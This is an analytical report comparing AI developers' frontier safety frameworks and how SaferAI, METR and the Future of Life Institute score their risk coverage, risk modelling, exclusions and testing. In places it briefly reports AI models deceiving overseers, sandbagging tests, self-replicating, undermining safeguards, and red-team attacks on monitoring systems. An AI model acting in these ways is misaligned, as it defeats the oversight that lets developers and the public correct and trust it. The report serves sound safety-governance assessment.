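Two broader reviews are less useful for counting. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that frameworks focused mainly on CBRN weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, which matches the Forum's three domains, and noted that some developers consider additional risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compares frameworks in general with international risk management standards. It treats "predefined frontier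 risks" as one of the concrete mechanisms frameworks introduced.

### METR's ties to the developers

METR proposed safety frameworks under its earlier name, ARC Evals. It presents the examples it has written since as illustrations, not recommendations. METR also works inside at least one company in the inventory, Anthropic. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research.

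This history is unlikely to have distorted the quotations, which anyone can check, but it could more easily have affected the choice of headings. METR had a view of what a framework should contain before most of these companies wrote one, and a company that used METR's examples or advice would tend to write a document that fits METR's categories.

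## SaferAI's scores for coverage

In METR's inventory, a risk domain gets the same kind of entry whether the developer wrote one line about it or several pages. SaferAI tried to measure the difference. Stelling and colleagues graded the same twelve frameworks, and one of their criteria is how well each framework covers the risks that researchers have already described.

That criterion is easy to confuse with the "risk identification" score that SaferAI gives each company, which combines coverage with three other things. OpenAI came first on risk identification with 32%. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, even though Google DeepMind's framework named all four domains that SaferAI expects and Meta's named only two.

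### How SaferAI grades a framework

The 65 criteria come from Campos and colleagues, who drew on practices from older high-risk industries. Under their approach, a developer first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses measurable signs that a model is becoming dangerous (key risk indicators) and measurable signs that its safeguards work (key control indicators). When a model crosses a danger threshold, the safeguards must reach a matching level. If they can't, the developer pauses development until they can.

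Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each domain, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Meta scored 75% on this because it described, for each of its domains, the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

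Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"), which a company can hardly break. Stelling and colleagues argue that a framework should settle, before a risk materialises, what the company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan.

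SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, were based on everything a developer had published, including research papers and model cards (reports issued alongside new models). The later study counts only frameworks. Stelling and colleagues made the change because frameworks are formal commitments to continuing practice, companies that publish a lot would otherwise have an advantage, and model cards vary too much to compare. As a result, a company can get no credit for good work that its framework leaves out. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list, in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues did not want to reward a practice that Anthropic might since have dropped.

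One researcher initially scored the frameworks on risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored them on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall.

### What goes into the risk-identification score

Risk identification is one of the four headings in the scorecard, and each heading counts for a quarter of a framework's overall score. SaferAI calculates it as follows:

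- **Known risks, 40%.** Half of this is for covering the risks in the research literature, and half is for justifying any exclusions.
- **Unknown risks, 20%.** This is for searching for risks that nobody has listed yet.
- **Risk modelling, 40%.** This is for working out step by step how each risk could lead to harm.

Coverage of known risks is worth 20% of the risk-identification score and only 5% of the overall score. A company's explanation of the risks it left out carries the same weight.

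| Developer | Risk identification | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 47% | 54% |

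The last row is for a hypothetical framework that combines the best practice found anywhere for each criterion. Even this framework would get less than half the available points for risk identification, partly because no company scored above 10% on unknown risks, so it loses at least 18 of the 20 points available for that part.

The first column is a poor guide to which companies list the most risks. Microsoft and Cohere both scored 7%, although Microsoft's framework covers three severe risk domains and the closest Cohere's comes to any of SaferAI's four is malware. Amazon and xAI also named three domains each, but xAI scored twice as much because its risk modelling alone earned more points than Amazon's whole score.

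### What earned credit for coverage

OpenAI and Google DeepMind did best on coverage, with 75% each, though they reached that score in quite different ways. In their text, Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 63% and Google DeepMind 43%, but those figures are averages of the scores for coverage and justified exclusions.

Google DeepMind was the only developer that covered all four suggested domains, including harmful manipulation. SaferAI also gave it credit for going into more detail on loss of control. Its framework has separate levels for "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model working out that deceiving its overseers or escaping their control would help it reach a goal.

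OpenAI had no entry for manipulation. It made up for this by dividing the risks from autonomous models into four:

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone on long tasks
- sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test
- autonomous replication
- undermining safeguards

A longer list of ways to lose control is useful because they require different tests. For example, checking whether a model can copy itself to another machine reveals little about whether it hides its abilities from testers. Stelling and colleagues describe these subcategories as "tracked", but OpenAI's framework puts them among its Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds. METR's table omits that tier, so OpenAI appears to cover much less there.

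SaferAI can reasonably defend its choice, because the coverage criterion measures which risks a company has recognised and SaferAI grades thresholds separately. But for a reader who cares about binding rules, the 75% is too high. If SaferAI had given the Research Categories no credit and scored OpenAI's coverage at 50%, OpenAI's total would have been 27%, barely ahead of Anthropic's.

### What earned credit for risk modelling

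Meta's 2025 framework scored only 25% for coverage, but it offset much of this weakness with its risk modelling, which explains how the listed harms could happen. It scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve frameworks. xAI's framework came second with 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%.

Meta's framework starts from an outcome, describes a scenario that would produce it, and then names an ability that would make the scenario possible. In the scenario for the automated takeover of a corporate network, a model breaks in, finds sensitive data, gains higher privileges, moves between machines and takes the data out, either very quickly or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. The enabling ability is solving complex "capture-the-flag" hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. A tester can design an experiment from that description much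 more easily than from the word "cyberattacks" in a list.

xAI set out five concrete steps in making a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry. But the work was narrow, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no mention of threat modelling in xAI's framework for any other risk.

Several companies had only part of a risk model. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of different harms from low to very high and had the clearest process for prioritising them, but did not link the ratings to scenarios. NVIDIA had a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but did not seem to link the result to scenarios either. Anthropic expected outside auditors to check its threat modelling for model security, but not for its main risk domains.

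None of the twelve companies published a probability or severity score for a worked-out path to harm. Without these scores, a framework can show that a disaster is possible, but outsiders can't see why one scenario got more attention than another. No company scored above 10% for using red-teaming results to update its risk models. Meta's 41% is high only compared with the other companies' scores.

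### Why Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind

The table multiplies each company's score on a component by that component's weight. The points in each column add up to the risk-identification score.

| Component | Weight | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of known risks | 20% | 75% → 15 points | 75% → 15 points | 25% → 5 points |
| Justified exclusions | 20% | 50% → 10 points | 10% → 2 points | 10% → 2 points |
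| Search for unknown risks | 20% | 0% → 0 points | 0% → 0 points | 0% → 0 points |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 18% → 7.2 points | 13% → 5.2 points | 41% → 16.4 points |
| Total | 100% | 32.2 | 22.2 | 23.4 |

Google DeepMind scored 10 points higher than Meta for its fuller list of risks, but Meta scored 11.2 points higher for its scenarios. OpenAI scored 10 points higher than Google DeepMind. Eight of those points came from OpenAI's reasons for leaving risks out, and none came from coverage.

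Meta's lead over Google DeepMind depends on the weights SaferAI chose. If known risks had counted for 45% and risk modelling for 35%, instead of 40% each, Google DeepMind would have scored about 24% and Meta about 22%. OpenAI's first place depends much less on the weights. Meta would have overtaken it only if risk modelling had counted about twice as much as known risks, and OpenAI matched or beat Google DeepMind on every component.

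Stelling and colleagues set the weights based on their own view of what matters in managing risk. There is a good argument for weighting modelling so heavily. Adding a risk to a policy takes little work, and it is hard to set a sensible threshold until somebody has worked out what the model would have to do to cause harm. A company that has done this for two risks may be better prepared for those two than a company that has only listed five.

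SaferAI's formula adds the components together, so good work on one risk can make up for ignoring another. Meta's scenarios for taking over a corporate network did not address mass manipulation, a risk its framework did not list. The coverage score by itself is a better guide to whether a company has missed something important. Google DeepMind's coverage score was three times Meta's.

The companies with scores in the low twenties are nearly tied, so small differences in judgement can also change their order. If the scorers had given Meta 10% for coverage instead of 25%, it would have lost 3 points and fallen below both Google DeepMind and xAI.

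Meta also scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's overall ratings, with 21% against 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to SaferAI counting only explicit promises, while other reviewers count safety research and model cards. Meta had made firmer promises about risk modelling and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind often used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

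### How the scores have changed

SaferAI released an earlier round of ratings on 17 July 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported the next day that AI companies, including those that promote their safety work, such as Anthropic, were "nowhere near" having strong risk management. A July 2025 grading sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives risk-identification scores for five companies, using SaferAI's criteria and the same weights.

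| Developer | July 2025 | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% |
| Meta | 33% | 23% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% |

Some of these changes were obviously caused by revisions to the frameworks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, and its coverage score rose from 25% to 75%. xAI had only a draft framework in July, and all 5 of its points came from coverage and none from risk modelling. It replaced the draft with a final version in August.

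The change for OpenAI is harder to explain, because both assessments used the same version of its framework, version 2 of April 2025. Its coverage score rose from 50% to 75%, and its score for justifying exclusions from 10% to 50%. Going by the July sheet's figures, its risk modelling score fell by half in the later study, from about 36%. These changes partly cancelled out, so the total changed by only 5 points.

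Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow each company's progress, but OpenAI's scores show that a fixed method still leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Meta's drop of 10 points is therefore weak evidence that its framework got worse. Its coverage score stayed at 25%, and the whole drop came from risk modelling, which fell from a calculated score of about 70% in July to 41% later.

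The Future of Life Institute reports in its 2026 index that SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, but does not give the new scores. The study's scores are for the frameworks of 2025, so they may apply less well to companies that have since replaced theirs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had done so by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for its index, but OpenAI and xAI had not.

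Google DeepMind's version 3.1 still names all four of SaferAI's domains, so its coverage score is unlikely to fall. Meta's new framework adds loss of control and lists nuclear and radiological risks as an emerging area. If that raised Meta's coverage from 25% to 50% and nothing else changed, its risk-identification score would go from 23% to 28%. The new framework also covers only outcomes for which Meta can identify a causal pathway and a threat scenario that testers can simulate. Meta earned most of its points in 2025 for this kind of risk modelling.

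Anthropic's new score would depend on which document SaferAI graded. The Future of Life Institute found that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and sabotage and loss of control. These risks are close to SaferAI's list. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the only one of the two documents that Stelling and colleagues graded, has no threshold for manipulation. If SaferAI also graded only that policy in 2026, Anthropic would have earned no credit for naming manipulation.

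## The Future of Life Institute's expert grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's four headings for judging a framework. A panel of experts reads the evidence and gives letter grades instead of using SaferAI's formula. The panel also grades the tests that companies have run on their models, which SaferAI's study excluded, so readers can compare the risks a company has promised to test for with the risks it has tested for.

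### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute's staff first choose indicators, specific things to look for in a company, such as whether outsiders can test a model before its release. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, has 37 indicators in six areas. It covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no safety framework.

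Staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. xAI had answered the previous survey but not this one. Staff then put the evidence into grading sheets, which show the companies side by side and include the relevant parts of the EU code and of the Californian, New York and Illinois laws. The panellists may refer to these rules but don't have to grade by them.

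The seven panellists include the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each panellist grades the areas closest to their expertise, giving every company one grade from A to F in each. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one panellist can base a grade mainly on the choice of risks and another mainly on who has the power to stop a release. The institute averages the panellists' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades to get an overall grade. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the panellists agreed.

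Each letter grade requires a minimum average score, such as 2.3 for a C+ and 2.0 for a C. The Summer 2026 report gives OpenAI an overall C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text. The C is correct because OpenAI scored 2.28, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C. OpenAI had earned a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition with a score of 2.31.

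The overall grades in the headlines are a poor guide to which risks the frameworks cover, because only two of the six graded areas relate to that question. The other four deal with matters such as whistleblowing, public lobbying and how models score on safety benchmarks.

The Future of Life Institute describes the index as biannual. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the Winter 2025 edition on 2 December 2025, so new grades may soon follow those from July 2026. The July grades predate OpenAI's release of Astra.

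### Separate grades for promises and tests

The "Safety Frameworks" area covers published commitments. Its four indicators are the same as SaferAI's four headings, and SaferAI shared its evidence with the institute, but the panel decides the grades. The sheet on risk identification describes which known risks each framework covers, how the company looks for unknown ones and how it models risks. Unlike SaferAI's scorecard, the sheet has no separate entry for why risks are excluded.

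"Risk Assessment" is about the tests a company has run on its current flagship model. One of its six indicators is which dangerous capabilities the company tested. The other five cover the quality and independence of the testing: how hard testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities, whether the company ran controlled trials with people, whether anyone independent reviewed the results, whether outsiders tested the model before release, and whether the company pays people who find flaws.

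The table gives the grades for both areas. Numerical scores for each area are available only for Winter 2025.

| Company | Risk Assessment, Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment, Summer 2026 | Safety Frameworks, Winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B (3.18) | C+ | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | B (3.00) | C+ | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (2.68) | C+ | C+ (2.45) | C |
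| Meta | D (1.18) | D+ | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | D (1.18) | D- | D+ (1.50) | D |
| Z.ai | D+ (1.50) | F | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.00) | F | F (0.55) | D- |
| DeepSeek | D (1.00) | F | F (0.55) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F |

### Why the grades moved

Anthropic's new Risk Assessment grade, a C+, means an average below 2.7, so its score fell by more than 0.48 points. OpenAI's fell by more than 0.3. The panel's main complaints were that no company had run controlled trials with people on its flagship model or obtained a truly independent review. It made the same complaints in the Winter 2025 edition, so the lower scores are hard to attribute to worse testing. Two of the eight panellists from that edition had left and one had joined, and the panel may also have come to expect more as the models grew more capable.

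Z.ai's fall from D+ to F has a clearer cause. In the winter edition, the panel praised Z.ai for letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored. But Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing of GLM-5, the model in the summer edition, before release. The institute's staff found only one relevant result, a score on a public hacking benchmark, and they didn't consider it part of a risk assessment.

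The panel lowered xAI's Safety Frameworks grade from D+ to D even though it judged the same document both times, so a one-step change in this area can evidently come from the panel alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had not changed either, and it kept its C+.

Google DeepMind's grade fell from C+ to C even though its framework still names all the risks it named before. In the winter, the panel praised the company for adding manipulation and misalignment. This time, panellists complained that nobody had clear authority over safety decisions, that the framework had no audit mechanism and that the company had weakened its pledge to pause.

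Anthropic's grade rose to a B-, the highest in the area. The panel's summer sheets also included the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published after the winter edition had closed. That framework fills the Responsible Scaling Policy's gaps on cyberattacks and manipulation and may account for part of the rise, although the panel's published praise was for Anthropic's definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling.

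A company can earn some credit without having a safety framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, partly for having dedicated safety teams. Like DeepSeek, they had signed a set of Chinese industry commitments, and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, but one panellist dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference". xAI got a D, only one step higher, for a framework with named risks and some numerical thresholds.

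### Which risks companies have tested

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets are more informative about coverage than its grades are. The sheets list each developer's tests under five headings: biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. The table compares these tests with each developer's main framework. "Both" means the framework names the risk and the developer reported testing its flagship model for it.

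| Developer and model | Biological and chemical | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Both | Tested only | Both | Both | Tested only |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Both | Both | Both | Tested only | Neither |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Both | Both | Both, within loss of control | Both | Neither |
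| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Both | Both | Neither | Both | Tested only |

Some entries involve judgement. OpenAI's framework mentions forms of misalignment, but only among its lower-tier Research Categories. xAI's entry on manipulation is based on a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Read this way, the developers tested for all 18 of the risks their main frameworks name, and for four of the seven they don't. This is some evidence, though not strong, that listing a risk affects whether developers test for it. Developers may list the risks they already know how to test, and Anthropic's two extra tests concern risks that its compliance framework covers.

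Two panellists thought OpenAI's testing covered the broadest range of risks. The variety of its tests supports this view better than the number of risks covered. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 troubleshoot virology experiments, attack simulated company networks and find real bugs from OpenAI's own research. Outside testers included Apollo Research for deception, SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking, and the American and British governments' AI testing institutes. But the sheet lists no manipulation test for GPT-5.5. The panel's published remarks mention the lack of manipulation testing at Meta but not at OpenAI.

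One panellist praised Anthropic's tests for automated research, scheming and misalignment. To judge whether Opus 4.7 could automate research, the company checked whether AI had made its models' capabilities improve twice as fast, and whether the model could replace its researchers. The second judgement relied partly on the impressions of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy. For misalignment, Anthropic tested whether the model could act covertly, audited its behaviour and analysed eight ways a misaligned model could cause harm. A panellist criticised the company for having "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". The only outside tester on the sheet was the UK's AI Security Institute.

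In Anthropic's cyber tests, Opus 4.7 succeeded 96% of the time on a set of hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark. Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models were close to the maximum score on tests of this kind. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold for cyber capabilities, so the result did not require the company to make any decision.

Google DeepMind is the only company with "Both" in every column. To test for manipulation, it had people talk to the model and compared the shift in their beliefs with the shift caused by material not produced by AI. The largest effect was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro and below the company's alert threshold. The panel placed Google DeepMind slightly behind the other two leaders for the detail of its reporting. Much of the sheet's information about the company's methods comes from a report on Gemini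 3 Pro.

On chemical and biological risks, the panel criticized Meta's framework, which discloses no benchmarks or performance thresholds for them and promises only "a combination of evaluations". Meta's testing was more substantial. The company found that Muse Spark could reach the framework's "high risk" level without safeguards, and concluded that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Outsiders have no published threshold to check that conclusion against.

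A panellist also objected that Meta's framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk". To qualify, an outcome must be plausible and catastrophic, must be currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and must have effects that are felt at once because nobody could feasibly remedy them. A biological attack could easily pass that last test, but a campaign that distorted public opinion over several years probably could not, however serious it became. Meta did test Muse Spark's skill at social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), but as part of its work on cyberattacks and scams.

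xAI's testing had what one panellist called "gaping holes", including the absence of any data on automated AI research. For cyberattacks, it reported two public benchmarks. It also reported that Grok 4.1 showed more deception and manipulation, but assigned the model no risk level. The panel found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so even the risks xAI both names and tests for have little hold on what it does next.

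DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral reported no relevant tests of their flagship models under any of the five headings.

### Gaps in the tests for listed risks

A developer can get credit for testing a risk even if its test was weak. The best evidence that a model would help somebody build a weapon comes from a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model, others attempt it without, and researchers compare the results. No company ran one on its flagship model in the summer edition. Anthropic had run trials on its previous model, Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates worked out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum, had run a laboratory trial with novices and several models, including Google DeepMind's older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

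Independent checking was also scarce. The sheet on independent review of companies' own safety tests is marked "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Outsiders also ran their own tests, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay them, and those who test an OpenAI model before release need the company's approval to publish their findings. OpenAI says payment never depends on the results, and the government institutes and METR have no financial ties to the company.

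The timing of the tests matters most for misalignment and automated research, since a model can cause those harms inside the company before the public uses it. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use. The report's text describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether external testing ended before or after broad internal use, but according to the sheet for Meta, external tests of Muse Spark finished before it. If the sheet is right, Meta did better than OpenAI on this point but got no credit for it in the text.

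### The complaint that companies test too few kinds of danger

One panellist objected that the industry had an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities", with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". They thought the prevailing focus was out of touch with real risks, including deaths. The Future of Life Institute had also reported in its winter edition that many significant categories of risk remained unexamined.

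This is compatible with the praise for OpenAI's breadth, because OpenAI can test more thoroughly than its competitors across a list of risks that is still too short.

OpenAI's framework has five criteria for making a risk a Tracked Category, and Meta's has the four described above, so the criticism that companies never discuss their choices is too strong if it includes the frameworks. It is fairer if it is limited to the reports on individual models. The grading sheets contain plenty about why companies designed tests as they did, but very little about why they tested for one risk and not another. xAI did explain that it emphasised biology because it considered the potential scale of harm greatest there, and OpenAI gave a similar reason.

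The index is narrow in some of the same ways. The institute's definition of the indicator prioritizes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improving AI, and misalignment or deception, and the sheets add manipulation. The sheet on dangerous capabilities has no heading for tests of whether a chatbot worsens users' mental health. The panel considers everyday harms in a separate area, but that area mostly records benchmark results, safeguards and incidents.

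Panellists could judge companies' choices better if the sheets listed the risks each company decided not to test, with its reasons. SaferAI already scores frameworks on how they justify exclusions, and the institute could use its survey to ask companies why they left risks untested.

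## The reasons developers give for leaving risks out

Five of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored give no reason for their exclusions. For example, Stelling and colleagues looked for Amazon's reason for leaving out manipulation and recorded "No relevant quotes found." xAI left out manipulation and automated AI research without saying why.

When a framework leaves out a risk without giving a reason, outsiders can learn very little about why. Amazon's published framework would read the same whether the company had studied manipulation at length and decided that its models pose no serious danger, or nobody there had ever raised the subject.

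SaferAI scores how developers justify leaving risks out separately from which risks they cover. A developer can score well on exclusions by covering all four domains SaferAI expects and dividing loss of control into more specific risks, because it then has no omissions to justify. Otherwise, it needs a well-supported reason for each omission. It gets extra credit for listing the risks it might add later and stating exactly what would lead it to add them.

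| Score for justifying exclusions | Developers |
|---|---|
| 50% | OpenAI |
| 25% | Anthropic, G42 |
| 10% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA |
| 0% | Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |

Under SaferAI's rules, a developer that scores above 50% on this criterion also meets the main requirement for coverage, even if it omits a domain. OpenAI scored 50%, and the next score on the scale is 75%, so it was one step away from SaferAI accepting its omission of manipulation.

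Google DeepMind's 10% on this criterion is puzzling. The company was the only developer to cover all four domains, and SaferAI praised it for subdividing loss of control. As the criterion is worded, that should have earned a high score. Perhaps the scorers wanted more subdivisions. A 75% would have raised Google DeepMind's risk-identification score from 22% to 35%, ahead of OpenAI's 32%.

The low scores also vary slightly between assessments. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 grading sheet, which uses SaferAI's criteria, gives Meta 0% for exclusions. The later study gave it 10%, although Meta had not changed its framework in between. Since 0% is for frameworks that never mention a subject, the scorers apparently changed their minds about whether Meta's general conditions for including a risk count as a reason for excluding one.

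### Partial explanations from Anthropic and G42

Anthropic's 25% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which explained two of its decisions. In a footnote, Anthropic recognised the risks of highly persuasive AI and said it was consulting experts, but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Stelling and colleagues answered that poor understanding is a reason to do more risk modelling, not to dismiss the risk. That is fair, but it doesn't fully answer Anthropic, because a company can study a risk for some time before it is ready to promise particular safeguards against it.

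Anthropic also explained why it gave cyberattacks less weight than CBRN weapons. It thought stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because the same abilities would also help defenders. It gave no reason for leaving out loss-of-control risks other than automated research. Anthropic said commissioned research, forecasters and experts in each field had helped it choose its priorities, and Stelling and colleagues thought those sources would have alerted it to loss of control.

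G42 said it might later add large-scale manipulation and AI systems making critical decisions without supervision, for example in healthcare or defence. It listed what it would consider before adding them, including near misses, advice from outside experts and changes in industry standards. SaferAI wanted more precise conditions and an explanation of why G42 had left out chemical weapons and automated AI research.

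SaferAI was in an awkward position because it was partly grading a list of risks that it had helped to draw up. G42 wrote that it had refined the list with METR and SaferAI, and SaferAI then commended G42 for naming the outsiders who had influenced its exclusions. The score SaferAI gave was still low, at 25%.

### Cohere's case against speculative risks

Cohere is the only developer that SaferAI describes as explicitly rejecting particular risks. Discussing frameworks that concentrate on nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomy and self-replication, Cohere objected that studies of how likely such harms are were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and that many had no clear threat model. It preferred to work on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

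In biology, for example, Cohere said that existing research ignored most of what an attacker would have to do after getting the information, and did not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. Cohere also pointed out that it sells to businesses, and acknowledged that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's reasoning a score of 10%. They wanted Cohere to cite the studies it found weak and to say what evidence would change its mind. They also argued that excluding a risk that is well established in the literature "carries a high burden of proof". That burden can't apply to every risk in the literature, since the AI Risk Repository alone began with 777 risks, but it is more reasonable for biological weapons, which nearly all of Cohere's competitors include.

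The score still seems harsh. Meta got the same 10% without discussing any of its omissions individually, whereas Cohere pointed out that the evidence lacked comparisons, a flaw researchers could correct. They have partly done so by running human uplift trials, so Cohere's complaint is now weaker, regardless of how large a danger those trials found.

More seriously, Cohere drew the wrong conclusion from the weak evidence. If the studies are poor, the size of the risk is unknown, which is a reason to test for it. Cohere's release rule makes this worse, because the company considers a model safe to launch when tests show no significant regression from the previous version. If none of those tests covers biological weapons, a new model could be much more dangerous in that respect than the last one and still pass.

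### Meta's four conditions and OpenAI's five

Meta and OpenAI published general conditions that a risk must meet before their frameworks cover it. The table summarises the 2025 versions that SaferAI reviewed.

| Condition | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a causal pathway to the outcome, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | There is a causal pathway to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI |
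| Measurable | No separate condition | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for severe harm |
| Severe | The effects would be large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible | There is a plausible threat model that would create severe harm |
| Net new | Nobody can cause the outcome now, at that scale or cost, with existing tools | The same, but judged against tools such as those of 2021, without frontier AI |
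| Instantaneous or irremediable | People would feel the effects at once, or could not feasibly prevent them afterwards | The same |

Stelling and colleagues regard publishing the conditions for including a risk as a strength, but object that neither Meta nor OpenAI shows which condition each excluded risk fails. Meta did not discuss the risks it left out. OpenAI, which had tracked persuasion in an earlier version of its framework, said only that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion".

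OpenAI gave a much better explanation for its treatment of nuclear weapons. It said that basic design information is public, but that building a working weapon takes fissile material, specialised equipment and a great deal of classified expertise. It concluded that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI therefore put nuclear and radiological weapons among its Research Categories, which have no High or Critical thresholds, though it also builds safeguards against high-risk requests about weapons.

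SaferAI commended this explanation because it ties the decision to an account of how the harm would happen. But it combines two different arguments. The physical obstacles make an AI-assisted nuclear attack less likely, while the secrecy only makes the danger harder for OpenAI to measure. The explanation also applies less well to radiological weapons, because a "dirty bomb" needs no fissile material. OpenAI added little about these weapons except that nuclear risks are probably much more severe.

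Stelling and colleagues also found it notable that OpenAI included automated AI research and Meta omitted it, even though the two companies' conditions were so similar. OpenAI argued that self-improving AI could make models' capabilities accelerate rapidly and in ways that are hard to track, and called this risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Meta did not argue otherwise.

Meta may have left out automated research partly because it started from specific catastrophes, whereas OpenAI asks whether an area of ability could lead to severe harm. Meta said starting from catastrophes would stop it from spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks from particular capabilities". Automated research is an ability that could contribute to many catastrophes, so it had no obvious place on a list of outcomes. If that explains the omission, Meta may never have applied its four conditions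 to automated research.

### Whether the conditions suit the developers

Three of the conditions in Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks can exclude a risk for reasons that have little to do with how much harm it would cause. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some of whose authors work at SaferAI, notes that an established safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. By that definition, a harm can be a serious risk even if it is slow, familiar or difficult to test. Stelling and colleagues do not accuse the companies of choosing their conditions for convenience. That charge would be an inference from the wording, since the frameworks do not show what the companies intended.

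Measurability is the clearest case. OpenAI does not track a dangerous ability, however much damage it might do, if nobody can build a good test for it. Developers build many of these tests themselves, so a company could keep a risk off its list by not working on a test for it. Stelling and colleagues say this condition may be "overly strict" and argue that the lack of a test doesn't necessarily justify dismissing a risk. They wanted OpenAI to explain why it couldn't use rougher measurements in the meantime.

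OpenAI can reply that its Research Categories hold risks that it can move up a tier when the science is ready. This is a good answer for self-replication, which is in one of those categories, but not for manipulation, which OpenAI left out of both tiers.

In 2025, Meta required a scenario that testers could simulate, which was close to requiring that a risk be measurable, though Meta had no separate condition for that. Its 2026 framework added a category similar to OpenAI's lower tier, for possible catastrophes that need more research "before they can be rigorously measured".

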